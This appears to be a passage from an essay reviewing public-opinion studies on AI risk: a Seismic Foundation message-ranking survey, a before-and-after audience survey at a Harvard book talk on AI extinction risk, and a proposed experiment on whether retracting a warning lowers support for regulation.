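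Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, studied which warnings about AI would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so each message was shown about 3,500 times in all.

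Messages about jobs did best and those about children came next, with little difference between the three versions. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though they came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. The researchers think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The ranking is solid, but it can't be used to test these explanations.

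The ranking also can't show how any message affects support for a rule, because the researchers had no comparison group that saw no message. Even the message in last place might persuade many people. The order may also have changed since. In October 2026, when Navigator Research asked people for their two main concerns, 44 per cent chose a category that covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, and 35 per cent chose one that covered job losses and an economic crash. These categories are broader than the messages, so the comparison is rough.

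In the third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, but had no comparison group. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. In both surveys, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went largely unimpeded.

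Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven bands and the median moved from one band to the next. Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

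The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already put the risk at around 50 per cent or more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 per cent. Some of the audience may also have given higher answers to please the speaker, who was one of the two researchers behind the result. The result suggests that an hour of argument can change the views of newcomers who are willing to listen, but it is weak evidence about the general public.

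The audience's priorities moved less than their estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the 2023 statement. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Overall agreement had almost no room for a larger rise. By the shepherd's rule, someone could also think the risk deserves priority whether it is 20 or 70 per cent.

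### The experiment nobody seems to have run

People who think AI is riskier are more likely to want it restricted. Lundgren and Tallberg found this in seven countries, and *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found it in the United States for both mild rules and bans. In the US study, people who trusted the government were also more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. These correlations do not show that lowering perceived risk would lower support.

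An experiment could test whether support for AI restrictions follows the claimed risk by telling some people that a warning about AI had proved false, then asking everyone about the rule the warning had justified. No such experiment appears to exist. Hoes and Gilardi raised people's concern and measured it, the Seismic Foundation ranked messages, and the Harvard survey followed an audience that heard mainly one side's case. None of these studies lowered the claimed level of a risk people already believed in or asked about a particular law.

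These results don't show how much concern would fall if a warning were withdrawn. If a headline raises concern by six points, retracting it may not lower concern by six. Thorson's work on corrected accusations suggests that part of a bad impression can remain after the correction. Someone who began to worry about AI because of one warning may also have heard others since, so their concern might change little if the first proved wrong.

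Researchers could run the experiment without deceiving anyone by using a claim that has already been tested, such as the fear that people would misuse GPT-2 or the expectation that mid-2025 models would significantly help beginners in the laboratory. But few people are likely to support a restriction because of either claim. The warnings that many people rely on, about jobs or human control, have not yet been shown to be right or wrong.
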